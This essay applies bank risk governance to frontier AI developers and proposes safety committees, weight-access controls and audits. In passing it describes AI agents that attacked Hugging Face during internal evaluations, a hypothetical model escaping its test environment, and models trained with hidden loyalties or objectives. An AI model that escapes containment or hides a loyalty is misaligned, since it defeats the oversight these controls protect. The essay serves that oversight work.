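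The OCC deals with dismissal in its 2014 heightened standards for national banks. Under these standards, the board or its risk committee should approve the CRO's appointment, removal and pay. She should have unrestricted access to the board, and no executive of a business unit should oversee her staff. Her staff should also report to the board or its committee if their view of a material risk differs from the chief executive's, or if he is ignoring the bank's risk rules in a significant way. This last provision is the most useful against capture by an executive, because it directs staff to bypass him.

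| Rule | Banks covered, by total assets | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank, section 165(h) | Publicly traded holding companies with $50 billion or more | A risk committee with a risk expert |
| Regulation YY, section 252.22 | Holding companies with $50 billion to $100 billion | An independent chair, quarterly meetings and a CRO with two reporting lines |
| Regulation YY, section 252.33 | Holding companies with $100 billion or more | The same, plus oversight of the company's ability to meet its cash needs |
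| OCC heightened standards | Mainly national banks with $50 billion or more | Board approval of the CRO's appointment, removal and pay, and at least two independent directors |

The OCC's standards are guidelines, so they use "should" where Regulation YY uses "must". The OCC can still enforce them under *12 CFR Part 30* by notifying a bank that it has failed to meet them, asking for a plan to comply and then issuing an order.

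### The three lines

The OCC's standards divide a bank into what regulators call three lines of defence. The first is the business units, which must manage the risks they take. The second is the independent risk function, which the CRO leads. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board's audit committee.

If loan officers lend more to property developers than the bank's limit allows, they should report the breach themselves. The risk function monitors the total and should notice the breach if they don't report it. Auditors should later discover whether either group missed or hid it. The bank should also have a procedure for telling the board and the OCC about breaches, depending on how serious they are.

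Units that provide technology services count as part of the first line. By the same logic, engineers who store an AI developer's models would be in the first line, and someone outside their chain of command would have to check whether they had made unauthorised copies.

The model fails if the second line depends on the first. Employees at Wells Fargo opened perhaps 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised, mostly to meet sales targets. In 2017 an investigation commissioned by the bank's independent directors found that the retail division's risk officer reported mainly to the head of that division, and that the bank's CRO had limited authority over the risk officer. The division head also set the sales targets that the risk officer should have questioned.

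The three lines of defence work because a loan officer, a risk analyst and an auditor have different bosses and can make different mistakes. AI could undermine this separation. If a developer used copies of one AI model for all three jobs, and that model were secretly loyal to the chief executive, the three lines would no longer be independent, even if they still reported to different people.

### What supervisors can do

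Teams of government examiners work on each of the largest banks all year. Under a system called CAMELS, examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. To assess risk management at smaller institutions, they look at limits, monitoring, internal controls, and oversight by the board and senior managers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance for Assessing Risk Management at Supervised Institutions*.

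Bank supervisors keep their ratings confidential, partly because news of a bad one could start a run. Secrecy also hides the supervisors' failures, since outsiders can't tell whether they have let a bank ignore a warning for years. The case for secrecy is weaker for an AI developer, which has no depositors to panic, although a regulator would still have to keep a security flaw secret until the company fixed it.

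Supervisors usually start with a "matter requiring attention", a written finding of a problem that the bank must correct. They can go on to issue formal orders and fines, remove individuals from the industry, and limit the bank's growth. For example, large banks must submit plans for how they could fail in an orderly way. If a bank doesn't correct an inadequate plan, regulators can restrict its growth or activities, and after two more years they can order it to sell assets.

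The best-known growth limit is the one the Federal Reserve imposed on Wells Fargo in February 2018. The bank could not grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and controls. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025. A limit like this costs shareholders money every year that the problem continues, so even a complacent board has a reason to act, and customers keep their bank while it does. But Wells Fargo took more than seven years to get the cap lifted, and a captured AI company could do a great deal of harm in that time.

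There is some evidence that close supervision makes banks safer. Supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) compared these banks with similar banks that were not among the largest in their districts. The more closely supervised banks had safer loans and steadier earnings, without growing more slowly or making less profit.

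### Do strong risk functions reduce losses?

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored the risk functions of about 70 of the largest listed US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. Banks scored higher if their chief risk officer was a senior executive whose pay was close to the chief executive's. The score also reflected the risk committee's experience and how often it met. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, better profits and stock returns, and smaller losses on their shares' worst days.

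Cautious bankers may both hire a powerful CRO and avoid bad loans, in which case the CRO deserves less of the credit. The two economists tried to correct for this statistically, but they couldn't assign CROs to banks at random. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) also found that US banks whose CRO reported directly to the board did better in the financial crisis than those whose CRO reported to the chief executive. Most standard measures of good governance, such as board independence, didn't predict better results.

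Other studies have found weak or opposite effects:

- René Stulz and colleagues (2021) found that setting up a risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that a good committee helps a bank take the amount of risk its board wants, which may be a lot.
- Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson (2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it.
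- Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017) found that large banks increased their use of risky new derivatives after appointing a CRO. One of their explanations is that other managers felt less responsible for risk once a specialist had the job.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much power a risk function had, while the less favourable studies mostly looked at whether a bank had a committee, an expert or a CRO. It is easier for a law to require a bank to have a CRO than to ensure that the CRO has power. The finding about experts also fits the example of the bank's bet, because directors who understand a gamble that benefits shareholders may be more willing to approve it. None of these studies looked at capture, so they provide little evidence about what a CRO does when the chief executive wants something improper rather than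 merely risky.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's assets tripled from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day. The government guaranteed all deposits, including those above the insurance limit.

The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, led by Vice Chair Michael Barr, found that the bank had exceeded its internal limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In 2022 the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model, which made the risk look smaller. It also had no chief risk officer for about eight months of that year. Regulation YY requires a chief risk officer but sets no deadline for filling a vacancy. A law for AI developers should require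 them to notify the regulator when the job becomes vacant and appoint a qualified acting officer within days.

The bank might have failed even with a CRO, because it had already broken its limits when it had one. It also failed despite more frequent risk committee meetings, which rose from seven in 2021 to 18 in 2022. That increase would have raised the bank's score on one part of Ellul and Yerramilli's index.

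Supervisors had already found many of these problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. In 2022 examiners had criticised its board's oversight, its risk management and its internal audit, and they were still preparing stronger action when it collapsed. Barr partly blamed the Federal Reserve's *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019), which sorted large banks into four categories and put Silicon Valley Bank in the one with the lightest rules. He also found that supervisors had come under pressure to gather more evidence before acting.

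At Silicon Valley Bank, people inside and outside the company noticed the danger in time, but nobody made the managers stop. Better reporting is of limited use unless rules set a point at which somebody must act. An AI law could, for instance, bar a developer from starting to train a larger model while a serious finding remains unresolved past its deadline.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

US regulators have since moved away from detailed rules on governance. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion (Federal Register 2025). The change would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to eight, which belong to five banking groups. The OCC called the standards extremely prescriptive and asked whether it should rescind them. The threshold was still $50 billion in late August 2026. Regulation YY would still require the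 holding companies of most of the excluded banks to have a CRO, but it lacks the OCC's provision on who approves the CRO's dismissal.

In March 2026 the OCC also dropped its requirement for banks with at least $100 billion in assets to plan how they would recover from severe stress. Jonathan Gould, the head of the agency, said such plans "distract from the real work of running a safe and sound institution", according to the ABA Banking Journal's *OCC rescinds recovery standards for larger banks* (2026).

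On 27 August the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation went further and issued a rule directing examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, according to Sanneh's *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026). Examiners can now generally criticise a practice only if it has harmed the bank's finances or could reasonably be expected to, or if it breaks a banking law. Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* (2026) notes that the definition of financial harm covers every part of the CAMELS rating except management. The rule took effect on 2 November. The Federal Reserve did not join it but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Redefine “Unsafe Or Unsound Practices* (2026).

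Supporters of these changes think supervisors had spent too much time on paperwork. The OCC quotes Jeremy Newell, a former Federal Reserve lawyer, who told Congress in 2023 that supervision was "overwhelmingly focused on examining processes" and not on banks' financial condition. The case of Silicon Valley Bank partly supports this argument, because examiners wrote many findings about governance but did not issue one about its interest-rate modelling until November 2022. But weak governance was one reason the bank left its interest-rate risk uncorrected for so long.

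Whether or not the new standard suits banks, it would work poorly for AI developers because it limits examiners to financial harm. A serious cyber breach at a bank can still count as financial harm if it leads to lawsuits or makes depositors leave. But a founder who gave a political ally private access to a model might improve the company's finances, and an examiner would then have no grounds to criticise it.

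### What would work at an AI developer

Bank rules rely heavily on capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. A supervisor can compare a bank's possible losses with its capital and require it to hold more. No one has an agreed way to calculate the expected harm from an AI model, so requiring an AI company to keep risk within a numerical "appetite" would mostly produce numbers it could adjust, as Silicon Valley Bank did. Some limits don't need this calculation, because a chief risk officer can simply count copies of a model outside the secure systems, accounts that bypass the logs, and tests that run without monitoring. A daily count of unmonitored tests might have alerted OpenAI's board before the attack on Hugging Face.

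Resident examiners matter because a bank's CRO knows that somebody outside the company will read her reports. Without them, a chief executive could push her out and describe it as a resignation. At AI developers, the law could partly replace examiners by letting the CRO report directly to a regulator and requiring the regulator to interview her when she leaves. That would be cheaper than stationing officials at every developer, but it would depend on her courage and would not catch problems she had overlooked.

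Regulators back most orders to banks with the threat of revoking a charter or deposit insurance, but an AI developer needs neither. A regulator could still ask a court for fines and injunctions. If a statute allowed it, the regulator could also limit the computing power a developer uses for training, much as the Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's assets. Computing power is easier to measure than most things about AI, but limiting it, like suspending a licence, would have no effect on a model that someone had already copied.

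The OCC's protections for the CRO do not require any of these arrangements. A developer could give its CRO access to the board, let the board's committee decide on her pay and dismissal, and instruct her to report a chief executive who breaks the rules. Internal auditors could check the access logs without relying on her staff. These measures would make it harder for a chief executive to act behind the board's back, but they would not restrain a founder who chooses the board. An AI safety committee's legal powers therefore matter more than how closely it resembles a bank's risk committee.

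A CRO measures the company's conduct against limits that its directors have approved. If a captured board approved a secret arrangement with a foreign ministry, the CRO might find that the company had followed every procedure. The statute would have to set some limits itself so that the board could not change them.

One bank rule might help against a foreign investor who gradually gains influence over an AI developer. Section 165(e) of Dodd-Frank limits a large bank's exposure to any single unaffiliated company to 25 per cent of the bank's capital, because that company's failure could bring down the bank. An AI developer's CRO could similarly track how much of the developer's cash and computing power comes from any one source, and report to the regulator when the share passes a legal limit. The directors would then have to explain why the company depended so heavily on one investor.

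## Safety committees with legal authority over AI models

A chief risk officer can warn the board that a model is dangerous, but someone else has to decide whether to stop the model. An AI developer could give that decision to a safety committee, a group of directors with authority over whether and how the company trains, uses or releases its models. No US law on frontier AI appears to require such a committee. Six companies promised in September 2026 to have an independent board committee oversee safety, but the promise has no legal force.

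### Five powers a committee can have

The name "safety committee" reveals little about what the committee can do. Its powers might be any of these, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Power | What the committee can do | What happens if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Receive test results and incident reports | The company goes ahead |
| To advise | Recommend a decision and expect an answer | The company goes ahead |
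| To delay | Postpone a step for a limited time | The company goes ahead on schedule |
| To approve | Refuse consent to a listed step | The company has to wait |
| To halt | Stop something already under way | The activity continues |

The power to halt activities is the strongest because it covers problems that nobody foresaw. But a committee that is busy, divided or badly informed will let a dangerous activity continue, whereas under an approval rule the company can't proceed until the committee agrees. It therefore makes sense to require approval for a few predictable steps and let the committee halt anything else. OpenAI's committee has both powers over releases and has formally requested two delays.

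### Releases, training and internal use

A public release is the easiest step to control, since it happens on a known date and outsiders notice it. But by then the company has paid for the training, customers are waiting, and staff may have used the model for months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's internal evaluations, so a committee with authority only over releases would not have had to approve their use.

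Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before a large training run, but a committee can still ask whether the company could keep it secure, and set points during the run at which engineers must test it before continuing. Internal use is harder to supervise because it has no launch date and engineers may expand a model's permissions gradually. A law would have to name specific events that trigger committee review, such as the first time a new model is allowed to run code on the company's systems or help train its successor. Authority over internal use matters most for preventing capture, because a founder who wants a private workforce of loyal AI systems does not need to release them.

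Legislators can easily overlook AI systems that companies use only internally. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Two members of Congress introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, even though the breach began in a test of an unreleased model. A shutdown order from the government could restrain a captured board when the board's own safety committee might not, but a committee can act before there is an incident to report.

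### What AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's internal governance practices and how it reviews risks when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

SB 53's whistleblower rules come closest to regulating company boards. A company must give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers internally. It must share their reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director whom a report accuses. If an employee reported that a founder had a private copy of a model, the company would not have to show the founder the report.

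New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but puts more weight on outside audits. None of the three appears to require a board committee, let alone one with power over models.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must make a board committee or another suitable independent body responsible for overseeing how they manage the most serious risks. The code does not require such a committee to have a veto over releases. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security.

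The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply its strictest rules to developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an outside assessor licensed by a Commerce Department official. The assessor would examine the company's governance practices and technical safeguards, for both internal use and public releases. It would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so managers could not ask for changes before officials saw the report.

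An assessor could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, but could keep it if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to adopt. This would give assessors a reason to report problems in writing. A separate yearly audit would check whether the company follows its own safety framework and whether the senior staff responsible for it have enough authority.

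The bill's rules on frameworks, audits and assessors do not mention a board committee. An assessor might criticise a company for lacking one, but the company could propose a different arrangement.

The bill's definitions are also poorly suited to preventing capture. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A founder who gave a political ally private use of a model might create no such risk. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The bill also treats a model as acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a committee that applied this test could approve a very dangerous model if its expected benefits were large enough.

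The bill may still change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, was reworking the bill and might proceed without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. Her version would add audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. She had released an outline but no full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lawmakers could add a committee requirement to that text and have the assessor's reports sent directly to the committee.

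### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies promised four layers of protection:

1. internal controls on what their models can do and how they behave, during training and deployment
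2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

The committee must also "ensure any issues identified are remediated", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But the accord does not give directors the power to stop managers from using a model, and without that power they cannot ensure that managers fix it. The National Law Review points out that the accord does not prescribe how the committee should work or what it must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties, no supervising agency and no duty to publish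 the audits.

The accord also does not specify whom the committee should be independent of. At SpaceX, Elon Musk could comply by choosing directors who have no job at the company but depend on his votes for their seats. OpenAI's committee already has more formal power than the accord requires.

Still, the accord may make legislation easier. Its signatories have accepted that a board committee is feasible, and the document says it may make sense to turn the steps into law. A company that falsely told investors it was following the accord might also face a claim for misleading them, although the claim would be over the false statement rather than the missing committee.

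### Audit committees as a precedent

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress required listed companies to have independent audit committees. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 directed the SEC to bar stock exchanges from listing companies that did not comply, which the SEC did in 2003 through Rule 10A-3. Every member must be an independent director who takes no fees from the company, including consulting fees, other than pay for board work. The committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor. It must have a confidential way for employees to report accounting problems, and it can hire its own advisers at the company's expense.

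The SEC lacked authority for this kind of rule on boards when it tried to protect shareholders' votes in 1988, but in 2002 Congress gave it explicit authority over audit committees. A similar statute could require a safety committee at every listed frontier developer. It would cover Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic regardless of where they were incorporated, and controlled companies would not be exempt, since they need independent audit committees too. But it would not cover OpenAI while the company stayed private, so Congress would have to cover private developers directly.

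Audit committees are also a limited model for resisting a founder. The rules prevent her from filling the committee with her employees, but if she has a majority of the votes, she can usually replace a member she dislikes with someone else who meets the independence rules. The committee can refuse to endorse the accounts because it controls the auditor, but it doesn't control the business and has no similar power over a product.

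### The duty to watch for danger

Delaware law already gives directors some reason to create a safety committee. In a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company, the Court of Chancery described directors' duty to oversee their company. Under later decisions, directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, or if they knowingly ignore the system's warnings. Such a breach counts as bad faith, so the company's charter cannot protect them from paying damages.

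Plaintiffs rarely won such cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, set no regular time to discuss it, and did not require managers to report on it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream.

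In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. The plaintiffs alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the audit committee focused on financial risks. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing.

AI safety is probably mission critical for a company whose main product is a frontier model, so directors of a developer incorporated in Delaware would be unwise to go without regular reports on it. SB 53 strengthens the case for such reports, because a developer that ignores its own published safety framework now breaks the law, and courts are more willing to find bad faith when directors ignore illegal conduct than when they take a business risk.

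Delaware's Caremark duty mostly protects a committee's right to be informed. A board that creates a committee, gives it a quarterly agenda and keeps minutes has a strong defence against a claim that it had no oversight system at all. The board does not have to let the committee stop anything. Plaintiffs sue on the company's behalf, usually after the harm has happened, and any damages go to the company. The duty does not govern the directors of Musk's SpaceX, because it is a Texas corporation.

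### Proposals for stronger committees

Fan and Nguyen propose changing state corporate law to require every AI start-up to have an AI safety committee of three independent directors with expertise in AI safety. Like an audit committee, it would recommend a compliance framework to the board and require regular audits. The SEC regulation that Fan and Nguyen cite as a precedent mainly sets disclosure requirements, and Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act supports their argument better. They acknowledge that the committee would cost start-ups money they need to build models.

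Their proposal gives the committee no stated power to block a release. They also suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, which represents investors, might publish a list of candidates. The list would help a young company find qualified people, but investors in a race to release models should not control who is on it.

Carter's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a new kind of Delaware company, the "Artificial Intelligence Corporation", with separate boards for management and technical oversight, based on Germany's two-board system. Each board would have defined authority, and AI systems would have to pass mandatory gates during development. These gates could catch a problem before a release date creates pressure to ignore it. But the oversight board would help prevent capture only if the person who controls the management board cannot choose the oversight board's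 members.

Neither proposal does much good if the committee hears only what managers choose to tell it. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) examined this problem at OpenAI. At the time, the company's leadership appointed the internal group that reviewed dangerous capabilities, and the group's members had no protection from dismissal. The group could decide that a risk was not real and recommend no action, so the information the board needed to restrain the chief executive came from people he controlled.

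Caputo would protect such teams as US law has protected officials at some independent agencies. The board would have to ratify appointments, the company could not fire members for giving unwelcome advice, and a separate fund would pay for their work. He notes that courts have become more hostile to independent agencies. But their objections mainly concern the president's constitutional authority over the executive branch, and a chief executive has no such authority over a company.

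Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos (2026) draw on their experience as members of Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, they argue that AI companies need similar bodies with irrevocable funding, members the company can remove only for cause, and a duty to publish reasons. They report that the board has issued more than 200 decisions, which bind Meta on whether a post stays up, and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about three-quarters of the recommendations in whole or in part.

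Meta's compliance with its Oversight Board shows that a company can obey outsiders on small decisions for years, but it is weaker evidence about large ones. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised it for acting hastily. Removing the wrong post seldom costs Meta much, and the company can restore the post. Blocking a new model could cost a developer billions of dollars, and no one can recall a model after the developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it works.

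### What the statute might provide

The best design seems to combine Caputo's protected staff with a committee that can refuse consent during development. For the largest developers, a statute could provide:

1. Three public-interest directors sit on the committee. A regulator, a scientific academy and the employees appoint one each, and only a judge can remove them.
2. The committee hires its own technical staff and decides whether to dismiss them. Its budget is a fixed share of the company's spending on AI. At 0.5 per cent, a developer that spent $10 billion over three years would provide about $17 million a year.
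3. Managers report serious incidents to the committee within 24 hours, and it can read any log and question any employee in private. Each quarter the chief executive certifies that managers have withheld nothing, much as chief executives must certify financial reports under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.
4. The company needs the votes of two members before it starts a training run above a set size, gives a new model the ability to act on its internal systems, releases a model or removes its safeguards. Two members can also halt any other use of a model that they consider dangerous.
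5. The committee decides within 14 days of receiving a complete file. It can extend this once, by 21 days, if it gives reasons. Silence does not count as consent, but a court can order a late committee to decide.
6. The rest of the board cannot overrule the committee. It can appeal to a court, which decides within ten days, and the company waits in the meantime.
7. Shareholders cannot sue members over an honest decision that reduces profits. Members lose this protection if they knowingly ignore a warning, and managers who evade the committee pay fines themselves.
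8. The committee publishes each decision and its reasons within 30 days. It can redact trade secrets and security flaws if it explains why and sends the regulator a full copy.

The rule on who can override the committee is the hardest to get right. If the board could overrule it, a founder who controlled the other directors could reduce the committee to an advisory role. If nobody could overrule it, two members could block the company's plans indefinitely. A judge would know less about AI than the committee, but could review its decision without rerunning its tests, by asking whether the members had evidence, considered the company's reply and chose a restriction that fits the danger.

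### A disputed release

Suppose a developer has finished a model, and a rival released a similar one two weeks ago. The safety team finds that the model sometimes escapes from its test environment. The chief executive wants to release it immediately and rely on monitoring. The head of safety wants five weeks to fix the problem.

A committee with only a right to be informed could read the test results but could not stop the company from releasing the model. One with the power to advise could make the chief executive answer its objections before the release. Under the statute, two of the three members could take their full 35 days and then refuse consent or approve a version that cannot run code.

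If the delay costs the company $40 million a day in lost profits, the total is

35 × $40 million = $1.4 billion.

If the flaw could cause an accident costing $100 billion, the delay is worthwhile when it reduces the probability of that accident by more than

$1.4 billion / $100 billion = 1.4 percentage points.

Nobody could estimate the probability so precisely, but the calculation shows why the chief executive should not decide alone. The company bears the whole cost of waiting, while other people would suffer most of the damage. Rewards that depend on beating the rival would make her even less willing to wait.

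If the rival's model has the same flaw, attackers can already exploit the flaw there, so delaying a second model prevents less harm. The committee should consider this, but it should not treat the rival's release as proof of safety, because the most careless developer would then set the standard for the rest. The committee could instead send its findings to the regulator, who could ask the rival's committee to investigate the same flaw.

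A model that escapes from its test environment is dangerous even before its release, so delaying the release does not address the most immediate danger if staff keep using the model during the 35 days. The committee should first use its power to halt work on the model, and let engineers resume only in a more secure environment.

### Expertise, dismissal and delay

Members of a safety committee have to notice when the evidence is thin and when the engineers disagree, but they do not have to design the tests. Having their own staff and an assessor's report would help with both tasks. Critics will say that part-time directors still cannot understand frontier models well enough to overrule the people who build them. However, expertise does not guarantee good oversight, since the chairman of Enron's audit committee was an accounting professor. The work would probably take several days a week around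 a major decision, so a statute should limit the other jobs members can hold and set their pay accordingly.

A more serious weakness of existing committees is that a controlling shareholder can replace dissenters. Neither the accord nor a requirement that members be independent of management addresses this. Protecting members from removal would take away the shareholder's power to replace them, but it would not shield them from every kind of pressure. Nvidia's board said on 17 November 2026 that it did not intend to bring back Jensen Huang, its chief executive, who had resigned during a scandal. As Lau and colleagues recount, the board reversed that position within a week, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. Safety committee members should have to record such contacts and publish them with their decisions.

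Vetoes cause delay, and Caputo accepts that safety teams with real independence would slow a company down. If the company provides a complete file, the deadlines limit the delay to a few weeks, plus any time needed for repairs or an appeal. A national law would still give an advantage to foreign developers without such a committee, and even a few weeks could matter in a close race.

Even with deadlines, the committee has an incentive to be too cautious, because it will be blamed if it approves a model that causes a disaster, while few people will notice the lost benefits if it blocks a safe one. Publishing its refusals would let outside experts criticise them, and a quick appeal would give the company a chance to reverse the worst ones. A legislature that gives the committee a veto has to accept that it would probably still block some harmless models.

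## Separating access to models from executive discretion

A safety committee can refuse to release a model, but its vote has no effect on a copy it doesn't know about. A trained model is a file of weights. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes two bytes, the file is two terabytes and fits on one portable drive. Copying it over a 10-gigabit connection would take less than half an hour:

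(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) / 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds

Unlike stealing money, copying a model leaves nothing missing, so the board may never find out unless the company records the copying as it happens.

### Five powers to separate

Copying is only one way for an executive to get around the board.

| Power | What one executive could do with it | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Keep a private model that no later decision can recall | Two approvals, limits on outgoing data, a register of every copy |
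| Using versions without safeguards | Plan or hack without refusals or a record | Logged access for a stated purpose and a limited time |
| Changing instructions or training goals | Make the model favour or obey one person | Code review, published rules, audits for hidden loyalties |
| Allocating large amounts of computing power | Train or run models for a private project | A register of large runs, checked against data-centre usage |
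| Granting outsiders early access | Give a political ally a lead over opponents | A list of recipients and equal terms for comparable users |

Most of these powers look like ordinary management. Chief executives routinely set budgets and show new products to favoured customers, so a rule has to specify how large a training run or how capable a model must be before it applies. The powers can also be combined, so someone who can both allocate computing power and set training goals could produce a secretly loyal model without copying anything.

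### The changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's experience in 2025 shows how easily one person can use the third power. Its model Grok follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives before each conversation. Changing the prompt takes a few lines of text and no training.

In February 2025 users found that the system prompt of xAI's chatbot, Grok, told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that a new employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it. On 14 May someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its prompt review process, but did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish the prompts,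 prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Publication was useful when Grok praised Hitler that July, because outsiders could see that xAI had recently told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims it could substantiate. xAI blamed an update that was live for 16 hours and led Grok to echo extremist posts.

The review process constrained the owner much less. The *New York Times* reported in September 2025 that xAI's edits had pushed Grok's answers to the right on many political questions, sometimes soon after Musk complained about an answer. Nobody called those edits unauthorised. A rule against "unauthorised" changes protects a company only from people who lack authority, and a controlling founder usually has it. Musk can also argue that he was setting Grok's editorial line, as a newspaper's owner may do.

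### What the controls would do

Forethought therefore recommends security that holds against even the most senior executives. It suggests requiring several people to approve any access to models without safeguards, or letting staff use such models only through an interface that logs what they do. It would be safer for a developer not to train these models at all, but this is hard to guarantee because researchers constantly fine-tune models (train them a little further), which can remove safeguards.

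Two-person approval depends heavily on who picks the second person. Suppose a founder makes an improper request, and each of 20 eligible approvers has an independent 5 per cent chance of agreeing. If she can ask them one after another until somebody agrees, her chance of success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent.

If the system assigns one approver at random and a refusal is final, the executive's chance of approval is 5 per cent. The approver should also work outside her chain of command, and she should not be able to dismiss him.

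Role separation applies the same idea to a whole project. Forethought wants different teams to control different stages of development, and several people to review all the code, so that no team could insert a hidden loyalty alone. Developers can also compute a digital fingerprint of the weights when training ends and store it in several places. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so checking it would reveal later tampering, but not copying or a loyalty inserted during training.

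Ordinary logs are little use if the executive can delete them. In a tamper-resistant log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so anyone with an earlier copy can detect a deletion. The board's committee and an outside body should receive new entries immediately. They also need to know each user's job, because a request that would be routine from a security tester might be alarming from a chief executive.

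When a company publishes rules for how its models should behave, outsiders can compare the models' behaviour with those rules. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, its models should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. But the constitution covers the company's main, generally available models and not some specialised ones, and a founder seeking such power would presumably prefer to use a specialised one.

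A model with a hidden loyalty might follow the published rules until it had a reason not to, so Forethought also recommends audits. In a 2025 test at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only converse with the model failed. This is encouraging, though nobody was trying to obstruct the auditors. Forethought also wants auditors to have the training code and its history of changes, and testers to try to obtain an unrestricted model and insert a loyalty, as an attacker would.

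Finally, several parties should have access to comparable capabilities, so that no one has exclusive use of the best models. Forethought would normally give wide access to models that are good at political strategy, including at least board members, auditors and all political parties. Hacking tools would go first to people who secure critical systems, and several government bodies would oversee military tools. Each additional user might leak or misuse a model, but Forethought considers giving only one actor access the worst arrangement.

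### Precedents from finance and nuclear weapons

Banks separate the people who trade from the people who record and settle trades. At Barings, a British bank, Nick Leeson did both jobs in Singapore. He hid his losses in an obscure account until they exceeded £800 million and ruined the bank in 1995. In 1994, internal auditors had recommended separating his roles.

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made this kind of practice a legal duty. Managers of a listed company must assess every year whether its controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies the outside auditor must give its own opinion. Section 302 also requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about any fraud by managers, however small.

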